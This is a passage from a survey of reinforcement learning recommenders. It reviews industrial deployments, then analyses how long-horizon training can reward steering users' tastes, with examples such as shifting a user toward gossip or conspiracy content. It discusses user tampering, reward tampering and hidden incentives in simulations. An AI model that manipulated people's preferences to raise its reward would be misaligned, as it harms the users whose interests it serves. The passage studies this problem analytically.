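Actor–critic methods train two networks. The critic estimates Q as above. The actor proposes actions, and training shifts it towards those the critic scores highly. Because catalogues are large, the actor often outputs a point in the space of item vectors, and the system looks up real items nearby. In the comparison by Zhou and colleagues on simulated book ratings, showing the single nearest item earned an average reward of 0.73, while letting the critic choose among all items earned 2.27. Training was also unstable, with sudden drops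 in performance.

Both families of methods can overestimate the value of items that rarely appear in the log, because there is little data to correct the estimates. Conservative methods deliberately lower these estimates. *Looking into User's Long-term Interests through the Lens of Conservative Evidential Learning* combines this approach with an actor–critic design and discourages recommendations that differ too much from the user's current interests.

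### Correcting for the policy that made the log

YouTube took a different route in the late 2010s. Chen, Beutel and colleagues (2018), in *Top-K Off-Policy Correction for a REINFORCE Recommender System*, used REINFORCE, an algorithm that adjusts the policy directly. For each recommendation in the log, it adds up the discounted reward R that followed and changes the policy's parameters in the direction

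R · ∇ log π(a | s)

where π(a | s) is the probability that the policy shows item a in state s. The more reward followed an item, the more probable the item becomes. This works if π itself chose the items. When another policy β chose them, items that β favoured get more of these pushes simply because they appear more often.

Chen and colleagues demonstrated the effect with ten simulated items, where item i has a reward of i and the old policy shows the worst items most often. Without a correction, the new policy learns to show each item with probability proportional to its reward times how often the old policy showed it. The two middle items get about 14% each and the best item less than 5%. If training multiplies each update by π(a | s)/β(a | s), the policy settles on the best item.

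This is the reweighting used against exposure bias, but it is harder over a long horizon because the reward that follows an item also depends on later recommendations. An exact correction therefore has to multiply the ratios for all later steps. Ten ratios of 2 give a weight of 1,024, and a few such records would outweigh the rest. Chen and colleagues kept only the ratio for the current item and capped it at about 20, which made training more stable but introduced some bias. When they raised the cap to about 148 in a live test, viewing time fell by 0.52%. They also had to estimate β from the log, because they did not control many of the recommenders that had produced it.

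In *Session-Level Optimization for Large-Scale Retrieval*, Matveev, Baikalov and colleagues (2026) try to keep more of the correction by training a music recommender with the ratios for several steps. They report a higher expected reward than with a single ratio. Their discount factor of 0.9 gives an effective horizon of ten tracks, or perhaps half an hour of listening.

YouTube also needed to fill a whole page. If the system draws K items from the policy, an item with probability π appears on the page with probability 1 − (1 − π)^K. Once an item is almost sure to appear, making it still more probable gains nothing. The top-K correction therefore multiplies each update by

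K · (1 − π)^(K−1)

With K = 16, the multiplier is close to 16 for an item whose probability is near 0, 3.3 at a probability of 0.1, and 0.56 at 0.2. Training therefore soon stops raising the probability of the top item, which leaves room for the second-best item.

### Splitting the value of a slate

Value-based methods face the same problem in another form, because Q would need a separate estimate for every possible slate. SlateQ, the method in *Reinforcement Learning for Slate-based Recommender Systems* (2019), avoids this with two assumptions. The user picks at most one item from a slate, and the reward and the next state depend only on the item picked. The value of slate A is then

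Q(s, A) = Σ_{i ∈ A} P(i | s, A) · Q̄(s, i)

where P(i | s, A) is the chance that the user picks item i and Q̄(s, i) is the item's long-run value once picked. Ordinary click models already supply the first factor, so only Q̄ is new.

An attractive item with little long-run value can lower a slate's value by drawing clicks away from better items. Suppose a slate offers Ben boxing, worth 1 point and picked half the time, and baking, worth 1.8 and picked 30% of the time. If picking nothing is worth 0, the slate's value is 0.5 × 1 + 0.3 × 1.8 = 1.04. If the recommender replaces boxing with a duller video, also worth 1 point, that Ben would pick only 9% of the time, baking's share rises to about 55% and the slate's value rises to 1.07.

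The second assumption is a simplification, since a thumbnail the user doesn't click may still arouse curiosity or annoyance. In a simulation that satisfied the assumptions, SlateQ's best version scored 174.6 per session, compared with 166.3 for a myopic recommender and 159.2 for random slates. In another run, a system that learned a value for each whole slate scored lower than a simple version of SlateQ (164.2 against 170.7) and took about six times as long to train.

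The SlateQ team showed on YouTube that a myopic recommender needs few changes to become a long-horizon one. They kept the neural network, its inputs and its click predictions, but replaced predicted immediate engagement in the ranking score with a SARSA estimate of Q̄. They then ordered the slate by appeal times Q̄, which is the controller's ranking rule with engagement in place of profit. Because people return to the homepage at irregular intervals, the team discounted rewards by elapsed time instead of by visit.

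### Evaluating a policy before anyone uses it

Hiding the next edge doesn't show whether a new policy would earn more over a month, because the old policy influenced both the users' clicks and their later states. Matveev and colleagues describe two basic remedies. One is to fit a model of users and run the new policy on it. This gives steady estimates, but they may be badly wrong wherever the new policy departs from the log. The other is to reweight the logged rewards by π/β. These estimates are right on average if β is known and gives some chance to every item the new policy might show, but they can vary wildly.

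The doubly robust estimator combines them. For a single step it is

V̂(s) + (π/β) · (r − Q̂(s, a))

where V̂ and Q̂ are the user model's predictions. The second term corrects the model wherever the log shows it to be wrong. Suppose the new policy would show boxing with probability 0.5 and the old one did so with probability 0.1, so that the weight is 5, and the model predicts that 60% of viewers watch. Each viewer who watches adds 5 × 0.4 = 2 to the estimate, and each one who doesn't subtracts 5 × 0.6 = 3. If 60% really do watch, the corrections cancel out.

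The estimator is unbiased if either β or the user model is exactly right. A platform usually must estimate both from the same log, and over many steps the weights multiply as they do in training.

The long-horizon policy of Matveev and colleagues beat next-track prediction models by this kind of estimate on Yambda-5B, a large public set of listening records. They also had the system simulate a listener's future responses and choose the track with the highest predicted return. More simulation led to higher predicted returns, but this is weak evidence about real listeners because a model of user responses both guided the choice and supplied the score.

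### Live tests at YouTube and Meta

The better evidence comes from A/B tests, in which a platform randomly gives some users the new system and compares them with a control group. YouTube's REINFORCE system was one of many components that proposed videos for a separate model to rank. Viewing time was the main measure of success, and training summed rewards over a window of 4 to 10 hours.

Chen and colleagues tested one change at a time, in trials that lasted days. Adding data from a small group of users who received partly random recommendations raised viewing time by 0.07%. The correction for old logs did not significantly change viewing time, but users watched 0.53% more videos, and the share of proposals from outside the most-proposed videos nearly tripled. The top-K correction raised viewing time by 0.85%. As *A Survey of Reinforcement Learning For Economics* (2026) points out, each version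 became the control for the next, so these gains can't be added together.

Both groups in each test used the same reward function, so the tests show the value of better training methods but do not compare a reward summed over hours with an immediate one.

Meta tried a longer horizon on a system that about 2 billion people used each day. In Xu, Bhandari and colleagues (2023), in *Optimizing Long-term Value for Auction-Based Recommender Systems via On-Policy Reinforcement Learning*, advertisers bid for a place on the user's screen, and the existing score f was the bid times the predicted chance of a conversion. A conversion is the response the advertiser wants, such as a purchase or a subscription. The new score was

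(1 − α) · f(s, a) + α · Q̂(s, a)

where Q̂ is a SARSA estimate of present and future conversions. The weight α was 0.96, but because the two terms have different scales, Q̂ contributed less than 8% of the total. The team wanted to stay close to a system that earns much of the company's revenue.

The state combined a summary of the user's past interactions with vectors from graph models that Meta had trained on wider activity. Each step was one day. Training covered a 15-day window, which Xu and colleagues equate with a discount factor of about 0.8, so the effective horizon was about five days.

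Over six weeks, with 40 million users in each group, weekly conversions rose by 4% to 10% while the number of items shown stayed about the same. This is a large effect for a mature platform. But Q̂ also includes immediate conversions and doesn't multiply them by the bid, so adding Q̂ shifts the ranking away from high bids and towards likely conversions. That would raise conversions even at γ = 0. A third group with γ = 0 would have shown how much the longer horizon added. The published results also leave out revenue, which could have fallen if the winning bids were lower.

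### A long-run value for each user–author pair

Kuaishou, the Chinese video app, has tested a method that assigns a long-run value to the graph edge between a user and the author of a video or live stream (Li, Gao and colleagues, 2025, *Reinforce Lifelong Interaction Value of User-Author Pairs for Large-Scale Recommendation Systems*). The state describes the user, the author and their past interactions, including the time since the last one. The action is a weight that raises or lowers the author's items in the user's ranking.

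Separate critics estimate how many clicks, substantial views, follows and paid virtual gifts will occur between the two. About 3% of records include a click but only 0.01% include a gift, so the critics share some layers, and data on common events can help them estimate rare ones.

A step in this model runs from one interaction between the pair to the next, which may be weeks later. Kuaishou could find both ends of a step in its stored histories only 47% of the time, so the team trained a second model on the steps it could match and uses that model's prediction of the next state for every interaction. Li, Gao and colleagues prove that the resulting error in Q is at most proportional to the prediction error times 1/(1 − γ)², which is 100 at γ = 0.9. That discount factor did best in their simulator. It gives an effective horizon of ten interactions, or about ten weeks for a user who watches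 a streamer once a week.

A test on live streams in Kwai, Kuaishou's app for markets abroad, ran from July to October 2024. A fifth of users received the new method and the rest kept the existing ranking model. Revenue rose by 38.6% (95% confidence interval 13.4% to 60.3%), while the number of people who sent gifts in a week rose by 5.4%. If the two figures cover the same spending, revenue per giver rose by roughly 32%, so most of the increase came from givers spending more each.

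Revenue is the closest measure to profit in these tests, but the size of the effect on it is uncertain. Some of the other intervals are also odd. One simplified version has an estimate of 11.9% and an interval from 5.5% to 32.3%, but the normal approximation the team describes should produce an interval centred on the estimate.

A second test, on Kuaishou's short-video feed in November and December 2024, used future watch time as the value. Watch time rose by 0.131%, daily time in the app by 0.083%, and weekly retention (the share of users who come back each week) by 0.021%. The team considers a 0.02% gain in retention highly significant at Kuaishou's scale.

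These results also suggest that simulators can greatly overstate gains. In a simulator that Li, Gao and colleagues trained on the KuaiRand recordings from the same app, their method produced more than six times the watch time of a standard ranking model. The live control may have been stronger than that model, but the difference between a sixfold increase in simulation and a live gain of about a tenth of a percent is hard to explain without large errors in the simulator.

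An earlier Kuaishou system, RLUR, was trained directly on user retention. Because return visits are rare and arrive late, its designers added rewards that come sooner to guide the learning. According to Zhu and colleagues, RLUR significantly increased the number of daily users.

### Generative recommenders

Since 2025, many of Kuaishou's reports have been about generative recommenders, which represent each video as a short series of codes and produce the codes one at a time, much as a language model produces words. *OneRec Technical Report* (2025) describes a single generative model that can replace a chain of separate retrieval and ranking models. A reinforcement learning stage then makes the model more likely to recommend high-reward videos.

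On its own, OneRec performed almost the same as the existing system, increasing time in the app by 0.01%. It did better when a reward model, which predicts how users will respond, chose among its suggestions. The table gives this result and those of three later week-long tests. Where there are two figures, the second is for Kuaishou Lite, a separate version of the app. LT7 is Kuaishou's measure of how much people keep using the app over seven days.

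| New system | Control | Time in app | Return visits |
|---|---|---|---|
| OneRec with reward model | Multi-stage system | +0.54%, +1.24% | LT7 +0.05%, +0.08% |
| OneRec-V2 | OneRec | +0.47%, +0.74% | LT7 +0.07%, +0.03% |
| Multi-Decoder OneRec (Kwai Brazil) | OneRec with one decoder | +0.37% | Users back on day 7 +0.19% |
| SWIM | Existing re-ranker | +0.35% | LT7 +0.05% |

On Kuaishou, changes as small as 0.1% in time and 0.01% in LT7 count as statistically significant. The main feed has more than 400 million daily users who spend over two hours a day in the app, so a 0.35% increase in time is about 25 extra seconds per person per day.

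The two tests from 2026 changed particular parts of the system, so their gains provide little evidence about the value of a longer horizon. *Multi-Decoder OneRec* (2026) added separate outputs for watch time, sharing and new videos, each with its own quota. *SWIM* (2026) replaced the model that picks the best of about 70 candidate lists.

OneRec-V2 is the clearest example of reinforcement learning without a long horizon. *OneRec-V2 Technical Report* (2025) describes a reward based on how long a person plays a video, compared with their history on videos of similar length. Videos in the top quarter get a reward of +1, videos the user marks as disliked get −1, and training ignores the rest. Later videos don't affect the reward, so γ is in effect 0 and the horizon is a single video. The developers chose playing time because it correlates with time in the app and with LT7. They acknowledge that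 the model doesn't optimise long-term value directly, and list doing so as an aim for future work.

Results depended on both the reward and the source of the training data. On the main app, training with a reward model raised comments by 15.5% and time in the app by 0.27%, compared with the first OneRec. Training on playing time raised comments by 0.9% and time in the app by 0.30%. Comments fell by 5.0% when the developers trained only on recommendations from the older system, but rose by 6.4% when they added OneRec's own recommendations. This fits the general difficulty of learning from another policy's log.

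In the main test, OneRec-V2 handled only about a quarter of the requests it could have served. In a smaller group where it handled all of them, views of newly uploaded videos without an audience fell by 44.7% on Kuaishou and 36.7% on Kuaishou Lite. This could eventually reduce engagement if creators leave when nobody sees their work, but a short test on 1% of traffic can't detect that. By contrast, *Multi-Decoder OneRec* reports a 2.1% rise in its measure for new videos with its quotas.

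Shopping sites can measure something closer to profit. *Diverse-Teacher On-Policy Distillation for Generative Recommendation* (2026) reports a 15-day test on 1688, a Chinese wholesale marketplace. In its method, which is related to reinforcement learning, a model learns from several teacher models' assessments of its own outputs. The value of goods sold was 3.4% higher than with an existing generative recommender (confidence interval 0.8% to 6.1%) and 25.3% higher than with a traditional one. Sales value does not subtract costs, and the traditional recommender differs in its whole architecture as well as its training.

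### How widely platforms use these systems

Reports from industry seem to conflict with De Pasquale and colleagues' statement that reinforcement learning methods for recommendation "remain largely experimental and are not yet widely deployed in production systems". Chen and colleagues described a recommender that was already running stably on YouTube in 2018 and whose production model included the top-K correction. OneRec was serving 25% of Kuaishou's traffic when its developers tested the second version, and *PIT* (2026) calls OneRec-V2 the current production baseline there.

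Much of the disagreement is about what counts as deployment. In the industrial reports, a system counts as deployed if it serves live users and reinforcement learning played some part in its training. De Pasquale and colleagues don't define wide deployment, but their remark is about production recommenders in general. A few very large platforms could all use such methods while most of the industry does not. Some of the industrial evidence also comes from trials. Meta's test reached 2% of its users, and the published account doesn't mention a launch to all users.

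A stricter test is whether the system optimises long-term reward at all. Matveev and colleagues at VK, a Russian technology company, argue that OneRec and similar systems really learn to agree with their reward model. By this stricter test, De Pasquale and colleagues are closer to the truth. The systems with horizons of hours, days or weeks controlled only part of the outcome, such as one source of candidates at YouTube, less than 8% of the score at Meta, or a weight on the ranking at Kuaishou. OneRec-V2 controls far more of what people see, but its reward covers only the current video.

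Storage is one practical obstacle to using longer windows. Xu and colleagues chose a 15-day window because Meta could not store longer histories for every user in a system that updates daily. They were working on a version that would look back up to 60 days.

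## Why a long horizon can reward changing users' tastes

Over the 60 days that Meta's engineers hoped to cover, a user's tastes can change, and the recommendations may be one of the causes. The argument that a long horizon rewards such changes has three steps:

- Seeing an item can change how much a user likes items of that kind.
- Tastes influence what the user clicks, watches or buys later.
- Training on long-run reward credits each recommendation with the profit that follows it, including profit that comes from changed tastes.

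The third step doesn't require a model of how tastes form. Suppose people who see a few boxing videos come to enjoy boxing and watch more of it. Both REINFORCE and Q-learning then raise the score of the first boxing video, and neither distinguishes this gain from the gain from finding someone who liked boxing all along.

Some engineers regard influence over users as a reason to adopt reinforcement learning. *Advantage Amplification in Slowly Evolving Latent-State Environments* (Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues, 2019), a paper from Google, describes the main promise of reinforcement learning for recommenders as uncovering users' hidden states, such as their interests, and influencing them, for instance by creating new interests. Steering is a change in taste caused by recommendations that the policy selects because the change raises its reward or because its designers want it.

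### A user who comes to like popular items

Suppose a recommender shows a user one item per step and gets 1 point for each click. The user initially clicks niche items, such as films about clock repair, with probability 0.4 and popular items, such as celebrity gossip, with probability 0.2. Each time the recommender shows a popular item, the click probability for popular items rises by 0.1, up to 0.7. The click probability for niche items stays at 0.4.

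Always showing niche items earns 0.4 per step, which is worth 0.4/(1 − γ). Always showing popular items earns 0.2, 0.3, 0.4, 0.5 and 0.6, and then 0.7 forever, which is worth

[0.2 + 0.1 × (γ + γ² + γ³ + γ⁴ + γ⁵)] / (1 − γ)

| γ | Always niche | Always popular | Always popular, by the user's first tastes |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0.40 | 0.20 | 0.20 |
| 0.5 | 0.80 | 0.59 | 0.40 |
| 0.71 | 1.38 | 1.38 | 0.69 |
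| 0.9 | 4.00 | 5.69 | 2.00 |
| 0.99 | 40.0 | 68.5 | 20.0 |

The break-even discount factor γ is about 0.71. It falls to about 0.56 if popular items earn 25% more per click, perhaps because advertisers pay more for them. The discount factor of roughly 0.8 in Meta's test would favour gossip for this imaginary user, but the one in OneRec-V2, which is effectively zero, would not. Mixing the two kinds of item doesn't help, because above the break-even point an early niche item only delays the rise.

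Under the ranking rule, the first popular item scores 0.57 at γ = 0.9. Of this, 0.20 is the chance of a click now and 0.37 is the discounted value of the change in the user's taste. The niche item scores 0.40 and does not change the user's taste.

Judged by the user's initial tastes, the popular policy is worse at every step, because it always offers an item with a click probability of 0.2 when one with 0.4 was available. The platform's reward doesn't include this loss, because it counts each click under the user's taste at that time. Carroll, Foote and colleagues (2024), in *AI Alignment with Changing and Influenceable Reward Functions*, call this objective real-time reward. In one of their examples, conspiracy content at first scores −100 with a user who dislikes it, but seeing it turns the user into a believer who rates each later showing at +100. Any horizon longer than two steps then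 favours showing content that the user originally didn't want.

They also observe that the same numbers can describe influence that seems welcome. If the popular items were operas that people learn to enjoy, the table would be identical. The calculation shows when changing a user's taste increases the recommender's reward, but whether the change is good for the user depends on which of the user's tastes should count.

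### The path from action through taste to reward

*User Tampering in Reinforcement Learning Recommender Systems* (Kasirzadeh and Evans, 2023) analyses the problem with a causal influence diagram, which has a node for each decision, reward and other variable, and arrows showing how they influence one another. In the simplest version, the state S_t and the action A_t determine the next state, which records whether the user clicked. Comparing the two states gives the reward R_t.

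That version of the diagram leaves out the user's hidden taste. Kasirzadeh and Evans imagine two students who have clicked the same three articles about student politics. One is interested in politics, and the other clicked because friends appear in the cover photos. The recommender has identical records for both, but the first student is more likely to click an article on national politics. The diagram therefore needs a variable for taste, x_t, with an arrow to the next state. It also needs an arrow from each action to the next taste, because what people read can change what interests them.

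With these arrows in place, an action can lead to reward by two routes:

A_t → S_{t+1} → R_t

A_t → x_{t+1} → S_{t+2} → R_{t+1}

The upper route is ordinary recommendation, where the user sees an item and clicks it. In the lower route, seeing an item changes the user's taste. For example, the user sees gossip tonight, likes gossip more tomorrow, and clicks the next gossip item.

*Agent Incentives* (Everitt, Carey and colleagues, 2021) calls the incentive on such a route an instrumental control incentive, because control of the middle variable is a means to reward. In the thought experiment that defines it, the recommender can choose which item the user sees and, separately, which item's effect on taste the user undergoes. The incentive exists if, under every optimal policy, choosing the effect separately would change the expected reward. For the clock enthusiast at γ = 0.9, a first gossip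 item leads to a total of 5.69 with its normal effect on taste and 5.32 without it.

Everitt and colleagues prove that a causal diagram allows an incentive to influence a variable exactly when a directed path runs from the decision through that variable to the reward. In their example of a recommender, the variable is the user's opinions. Emotional users may be easier to predict, so posts that stir up strong emotions could raise the click rate. According to *Incentives for Responsiveness, Instrumental Control and Impact* (2020), this incentive requires both a link from content to opinion and a link from the changed opinion to clicks. The theorem establishes only that some set of numerical values for the diagram would create the incentive, and Everitt and colleagues acknowledge that the method can't compare the strength of different incentives.

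Kasirzadeh and Evans use the diagram to define user tampering in two stages:

- User tampering is learnable if the recommender has an instrumental goal to affect the user's taste at some point, meaning that it can affect the taste and that doing so raises its expected reward.
- A recommender exploits user tampering if, in at least one state, its trained policy makes a different recommendation from the one that the same training would have produced in a world where recommendations had no effect on tastes.

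For the clock enthusiast, tampering is learnable at γ = 0.9 because showing gossip from the start has a return of 5.69, compared with 4.00 for clock repair. A trained policy that shows this user gossip from the start exploits that difference. If the user's tastes were fixed, gossip would return only 2.00, and the same training would settle on clock repair. Even when tastes can change, a policy might never find the higher-return plan, so tampering can be learnable without any recommender exploiting it.

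The literal definition of exploitation also covers some recommenders that do not steer users' tastes. Suppose a myopic recommender shows a few items at random to gather data, and one user sees gossip five times. That user's click probability for gossip is now 0.7, so the recommender switches to gossip. In a world with fixed tastes, it would have stayed with clock repair. The two policies differ in this state, even though the myopic recommender only followed a taste that changed by accident. Comparing the policies for new users, before any recommendation has had an effect, avoids this problem. But both comparisons involve a world with fixed tastes, which no platform can observe. This is one reason researchers study the question in simulations.

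### Changing the user or changing the reward function

Tampering with users resembles reward tampering, which researchers had already studied in other reinforcement learning systems. *Reward Tampering Problems and Solutions in Reinforcement Learning* (Everitt, Hutter and colleagues, 2019) distinguishes tampering with the reward function from tampering with its inputs. A recommender would tamper with the reward function if it altered its own code to count each click as ten points, and with the inputs if it added fake clicks to the log. A recommender that gets a real person to click more isn't tampering in either of these ways.

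Kasirzadeh and Evans argue that user tampering is "transition tampering". The user is part of the environment, and the user's taste is a hidden parameter of the transition probabilities. Tampering changes that parameter, while the rule that a click earns a point stays fixed.

The distinction affects which remedies can work. Several proposed defences against reward-function tampering assume that the true hidden parameters do not influence the next state. In recommendation, these parameters are the user's tastes, which do influence the next state because they affect clicks and the state records clicks. A designer could break the link by removing all signs of past success from the state, but then the recommender would have nothing to learn from. Another defence, rewarding the clicks predicted by a separate model of the user's tastes, might carry over. The designer would then have to work out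 how those tastes would have changed without the recommender's influence.

Other researchers classify the problem differently. Krueger, Maharaj and Leike (2020), in *Hidden Incentives for Auto-induced Distributional Shift*, give choosing news articles to manipulate people's interests as an example of tampering with a human-generated reward signal. Carroll and colleagues model the user's changing state of mind as a changing reward function. Much of the disagreement is about whether "reward function" means the platform's formula, which stays the same, or the user's own way of judging items, which changes. The platform's formula is the relevant one for choosing a technical defence, so Kasirzadeh and Evans's classification is more useful for that purpose.

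### Whether the incentive is there to pursue

An arrow in a diagram doesn't mean that a deployed recommender steers its users. Krueger and colleagues separate three conditions. An incentive is present if the behaviour would improve the system's performance. It is revealed to the learner if the learner would pick up the behaviour more often than chance, given enough capacity and training. The learner pursues the incentive if it behaves that way. They call an incentive hidden if it is present but not revealed.

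The incentive to change users' tastes depends on how far and how fast those tastes can move. If the click probability for gossip could never exceed 0.4, gossip would be the worse choice at every discount factor. A slow shift may be worth causing only over a long horizon. If each showing raised the probability by 0.01 instead of 0.1, always showing gossip would be worth about 2.9 at γ = 0.9, where the horizon is roughly ten steps, compared with 4.0 for clock repair. At γ = 0.99, where the horizon is roughly a hundred steps, gossip would be worth 59 and clock repair 40.

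Carroll and colleagues prove a general result of this kind for a simple class of models in which the user has two possible tastes and a particular action permanently switches the user from one to the other. If the average reward after the switch can exceed the best average without it by some fixed margin, then a sufficiently long horizon always creates an incentive to switch the user. Assuming that the switch is permanent is a strong assumption. If the new taste faded when the showings stopped, the switch would add less reward unless the recommender kept renewing the effect.

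The incentive can also disappear because users leave. Suppose each gossip item carries a 5% chance that the user leaves the platform for good. Showing only gossip is then worth about 3.6 at γ = 0.9, and showing clock repair is again worth more.

Departures don't always work against steering, though. Krueger and colleagues describe a recommender that can improve its accuracy by driving away users whose behavior is hard to predict. A similar effect can occur with click rates. Suppose each user sees one item per round, and 100 users click 70% of the time while another 100 click 20% of the time. The average click rate is 45%. If everyone in the less active group leaves, the average rises to 70%, but the number of clicks per round falls from 90 to 70. The departures therefore help a system judged on its average click rate but not one judged on total clicks.

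A long horizon sometimes removes a harmful incentive, because it counts later losses as well as later gains. Clickbait earns clicks today but disappoints users, who then trust the recommendations less. A myopic recommender shows it anyway, because it counts only the immediate clicks. Carroll and colleagues note that avoiding clickbait was one of YouTube's reasons for exploring longer horizons.

Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues model a similar conflict between "Chocolate", which is engaging but lowers the user's satisfaction with the service, and "Kale", which is less engaging but raises it. Satisfaction s depends on past exposure p:

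p ← βp + 1 after Kale, and p ← βp − 1 after Chocolate

s = 1 / (1 + e^(−τp))

Expected engagement is satisfaction, s, times the item's basic appeal. In this example, β = 0.9, τ = 0.25, and basic appeal is 1 for Chocolate and 0.5 for Kale. Over time, showing only Chocolate drives both satisfaction and engagement down to 0.08, while showing only Kale raises satisfaction to 0.92 and engagement to 0.46. A recommender with a long enough horizon would therefore show Kale to a dissatisfied user. It would be changing the user's state for the sake of reward, though most people would probably approve of this change.

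### Hidden and faint incentives

A short horizon normally keeps a recommender from learning about the incentive to steer users' tastes. With γ = 0, training doesn't connect tonight's recommendation with next week's clicks, so the recommender can't learn that recommending gossip now brings more clicks later. The incentive still exists in the sense that steering would raise the platform's long-run revenue.

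Krueger and colleagues warn that a change in the training procedure can reveal an incentive to change users' tastes, even if each model is myopic. In population-based training, many copies of a model learn in parallel, and the procedure regularly replaces the worst performers with copies of the best. A copy that happens to have made its users more predictable scores well afterwards, so the procedure copies it. The researchers observed this in simulations. An A/B test could plausibly have the same effect. If a platform compares two myopic recommenders for six weeks, with the same users in each group throughout, it may choose the one that shifted tastes in a profitable direction.

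Even a revealed incentive may be too weak to influence a real system, because a single recommendation usually matters little. At γ = 0.9, showing the clock enthusiast one niche item and then gossip forever is worth 5.52, compared with 5.69 for gossip from the start. The difference is about 3%, and the user's responses are noisy. On real platforms the effects can take months to build up, and Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues put the relevant horizon at up to 10,000 or even 100,000 steps.

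The recommender also works from an imperfect summary of the user. Mladenov, Meshi and colleagues bound the resulting error in an item's estimated value by

δ ≤ ε · r_max / (1 − γ)²

where r_max is the largest expected reward in one step and ε measures how much the summary distorts forecasts of the user's next state. If the gap between two items is smaller than 2δ, the recommender may choose the wrong one. For the clock enthusiast, r_max is 0.7, so in the worst case an ε of just over 0.001 is enough to hide a gap of 0.17. At γ = 0.99 the multiplier 1/(1 − γ)² is 10,000 instead of 100. A longer horizon can therefore make steering more profitable and harder to learn at the same time.

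To solve this, they have the recommender commit to each choice for several steps, which makes the consequences easier to see. If the clock enthusiast must get either five niche items or five gossip items before the usual run of gossip, the gap grows from 0.17 to 0.69. The technique would be as useful to a platform for learning that gossip increases long-term reward as for learning that Kale does.

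The data can be another obstacle. Suppose a user's taste for gossip grew only when they saw it several times in a row. If an old recommender showed gossip at random one time in ten, the chance of any given five recommendations in a row all being gossip would be 1 in 100,000, so its log would contain almost no evidence of the later gains. Carroll and colleagues also point out that a system can't carry out a plan during training if the plan takes more steps than its horizon allows.

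### Taste shifts without an incentive

A myopic recommender can also shift tastes. If the clock enthusiast had started with a 0.5 probability of clicking on gossip, the recommender would have shown gossip because it was more likely to get a click that day. As a side effect, the probability would then have risen to 0.7.

Jiang, Chiappa and colleagues (2019), in *Degenerate Feedback Loops in Recommender Systems*, study how far such side effects can go. They call a user's interests degenerate if those interests move arbitrarily far from where they started. In their simulation, clicking on an item moves the user's interest in it by a small amount specific to that item, and seeing the item without clicking moves that interest by the same amount in the opposite direction. The recommender shows 5 of 100 items at each of 5,000 steps.

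The researchers tried five recommenders, and users' interests drifted under all of them. Drift was slowest under the recommender that chose items at random and faster under two bandit algorithms. It was faster still under a recommender that knew the user's current interests perfectly and always showed the five items that interested them most. Drift was fastest by far under a recommender that chose the items with the strongest reinforcing effect, which maximises engagement over the long run. The comparison between these last two is the most relevant to steering, because both had perfect information but only the second selected items for their effect on interests. The researchers gave it knowledge of those effects, however, so the result doesn't show that a recommender would learn the strategy from data.

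In this model, adding a little random noise to the recommender with perfect knowledge made users' interests drift faster, because the noise occasionally brought up items with stronger reinforcing effects, which then stayed at the top. Larger amounts of noise slowed the drift. Some exploration, which platforms add to get better data, could therefore speed up changes in taste.

Dean and Morgenstern (2022), in *Preference Dynamics Under Personalized Recommendations*, reach a similar conclusion with almost the same rule for taste shifts as in Zhan and colleagues' simulator. The taste p moves along the item's vector q in proportion to the affinity p · q, where both vectors have length 1:

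p ← p + η · (p · q) · q

The model then rescales p to length 1. Suppose the user's initial affinity for an item, p · q, is 0.5 and the step size η is 0.1. After the user is shown the item 10 times, the affinity is 0.83, and after 20 times it is 0.97. The user's taste ends up matching the item almost perfectly, whatever it was before. If many users start near the same item, their tastes converge on it, a loss of variety that Dean and Morgenstern call mode collapse.

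This takes almost no planning. Any item the user likes even slightly will eventually earn close to the maximum reward. The item closest to the user's present taste gives the best guarantee on total reward, and a myopic recommender would choose it anyway. So in this model, a long horizon adds little reason to steer tastes, even though they can change greatly. An incentive to steer depends on differences between items like the one in the earlier example, where the click probability can rise to 0.7 for gossip but not for clock repair.

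Retraining can add to the drift. *Preference Amplification in Recommender Systems* (Kalimeris, Bhagat and colleagues, 2021) analyses a matrix factorization system whose users like high-scoring items slightly more, and low-scoring items slightly less, than the system predicts. The system updates a user's vector to fit each response. The paper proves that, if the items are varied enough, the expected update always makes the vector longer. A longer vector means more extreme scores, so the next round of recommendations concentrates more on the user's favourites. The process could stop only at a vector of zeros, which represents a user with no preferences, and even the smallest departure from zero grows.

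These models all assume that liking something leads to liking it more. But people also get bored, and Dean and Morgenstern cite evidence that users tire quickly of very similar recommendations. Boredom would weaken or reverse the loop. How common each response is among real users has to be measured, because it can't be derived from the models.

Researchers also disagree about whether a myopic system can have an incentive to change tastes. For Everitt and colleagues, a system has no incentive to cause a side effect that doesn't contribute to its reward. Under Carroll and colleagues' broader definition, an objective creates an incentive for influence whenever every optimal policy makes the user's tastes develop differently than they would have if the system had done nothing. Clickbait in a myopic recommender meets only the broader definition.

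The narrow definition applies even to a single step when the reward is a rating that the user gives after watching, because the video can change the taste by which the user rates it. A platform that trains on satisfaction surveys could therefore reward persuasion without looking ahead. This doesn't happen with a click made before the user has seen the content.

An accurate myopic recommender may also shift users' tastes, so a shift is poor evidence that a system is steering them. For the same reason, removing the incentive to change tastes won't keep them still. Krueger and colleagues point out that having no incentive to change preferences is different from having an incentive to preserve them. In simulations for *Path-Specific Objectives for Safer Agent Incentives* (2022), training without the incentive reduced the change in users' preferences but didn't stop it. Preferences drifted faster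 when users saw the same topic more often, and an accurate recommender often shows people the same topics.

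## Simulations in which recommenders learn to shift tastes

In a simulation, unlike on a real platform, researchers can measure users' tastes directly and rerun the simulation with the same users and a different recommender. Three groups have used simulations to test whether a recommender learns to shift users' tastes when doing so would increase its reward. The earliest of these experiments, by Krueger and colleagues, used learners that were meant to maximize only immediate reward.

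### Myopic learners that give up reward now

Krueger and colleagues began with two "unit tests", tasks so simple that any learner able to pick up the long-run strategy should do so.

One is a prediction task in which the learner predicts two random numbers each round, both zero on average, and its loss is the squared error. Predicting zero for both minimises the expected loss in the current round. But if the learner predicts more than 0.5 for one number, the other will be exactly zero in the next round. If both numbers have a variance of 1, always predicting zero gives an average loss of 2 per round. Predicting just over 0.5 for the same number every round adds about 0.25 to the loss on that number and removes the loss on the other, for a total of about 1.25. A learner that minimises only the current error has no reason to do this, because the loss falls only in the next round.

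The other test adapts the prisoner's dilemma, a game in which each player gains by defecting but both do better if both cooperate. Here the learner plays against its own previous move.

| | Defects now | Cooperates now |
|---|---|---|
| Defected last round | −0.5 | −1 |
| Cooperated last round | 0.5 | 0 |

Cooperating lowers the reward by half a point now and raises it by a full point in the next round, so it increases the total discounted reward whenever the discount factor γ is above 0.5. It corresponds to showing gossip to the clock enthusiast. The learners had γ = 0, so the intended behaviour was to defect, and a learner that mostly cooperated failed the test.

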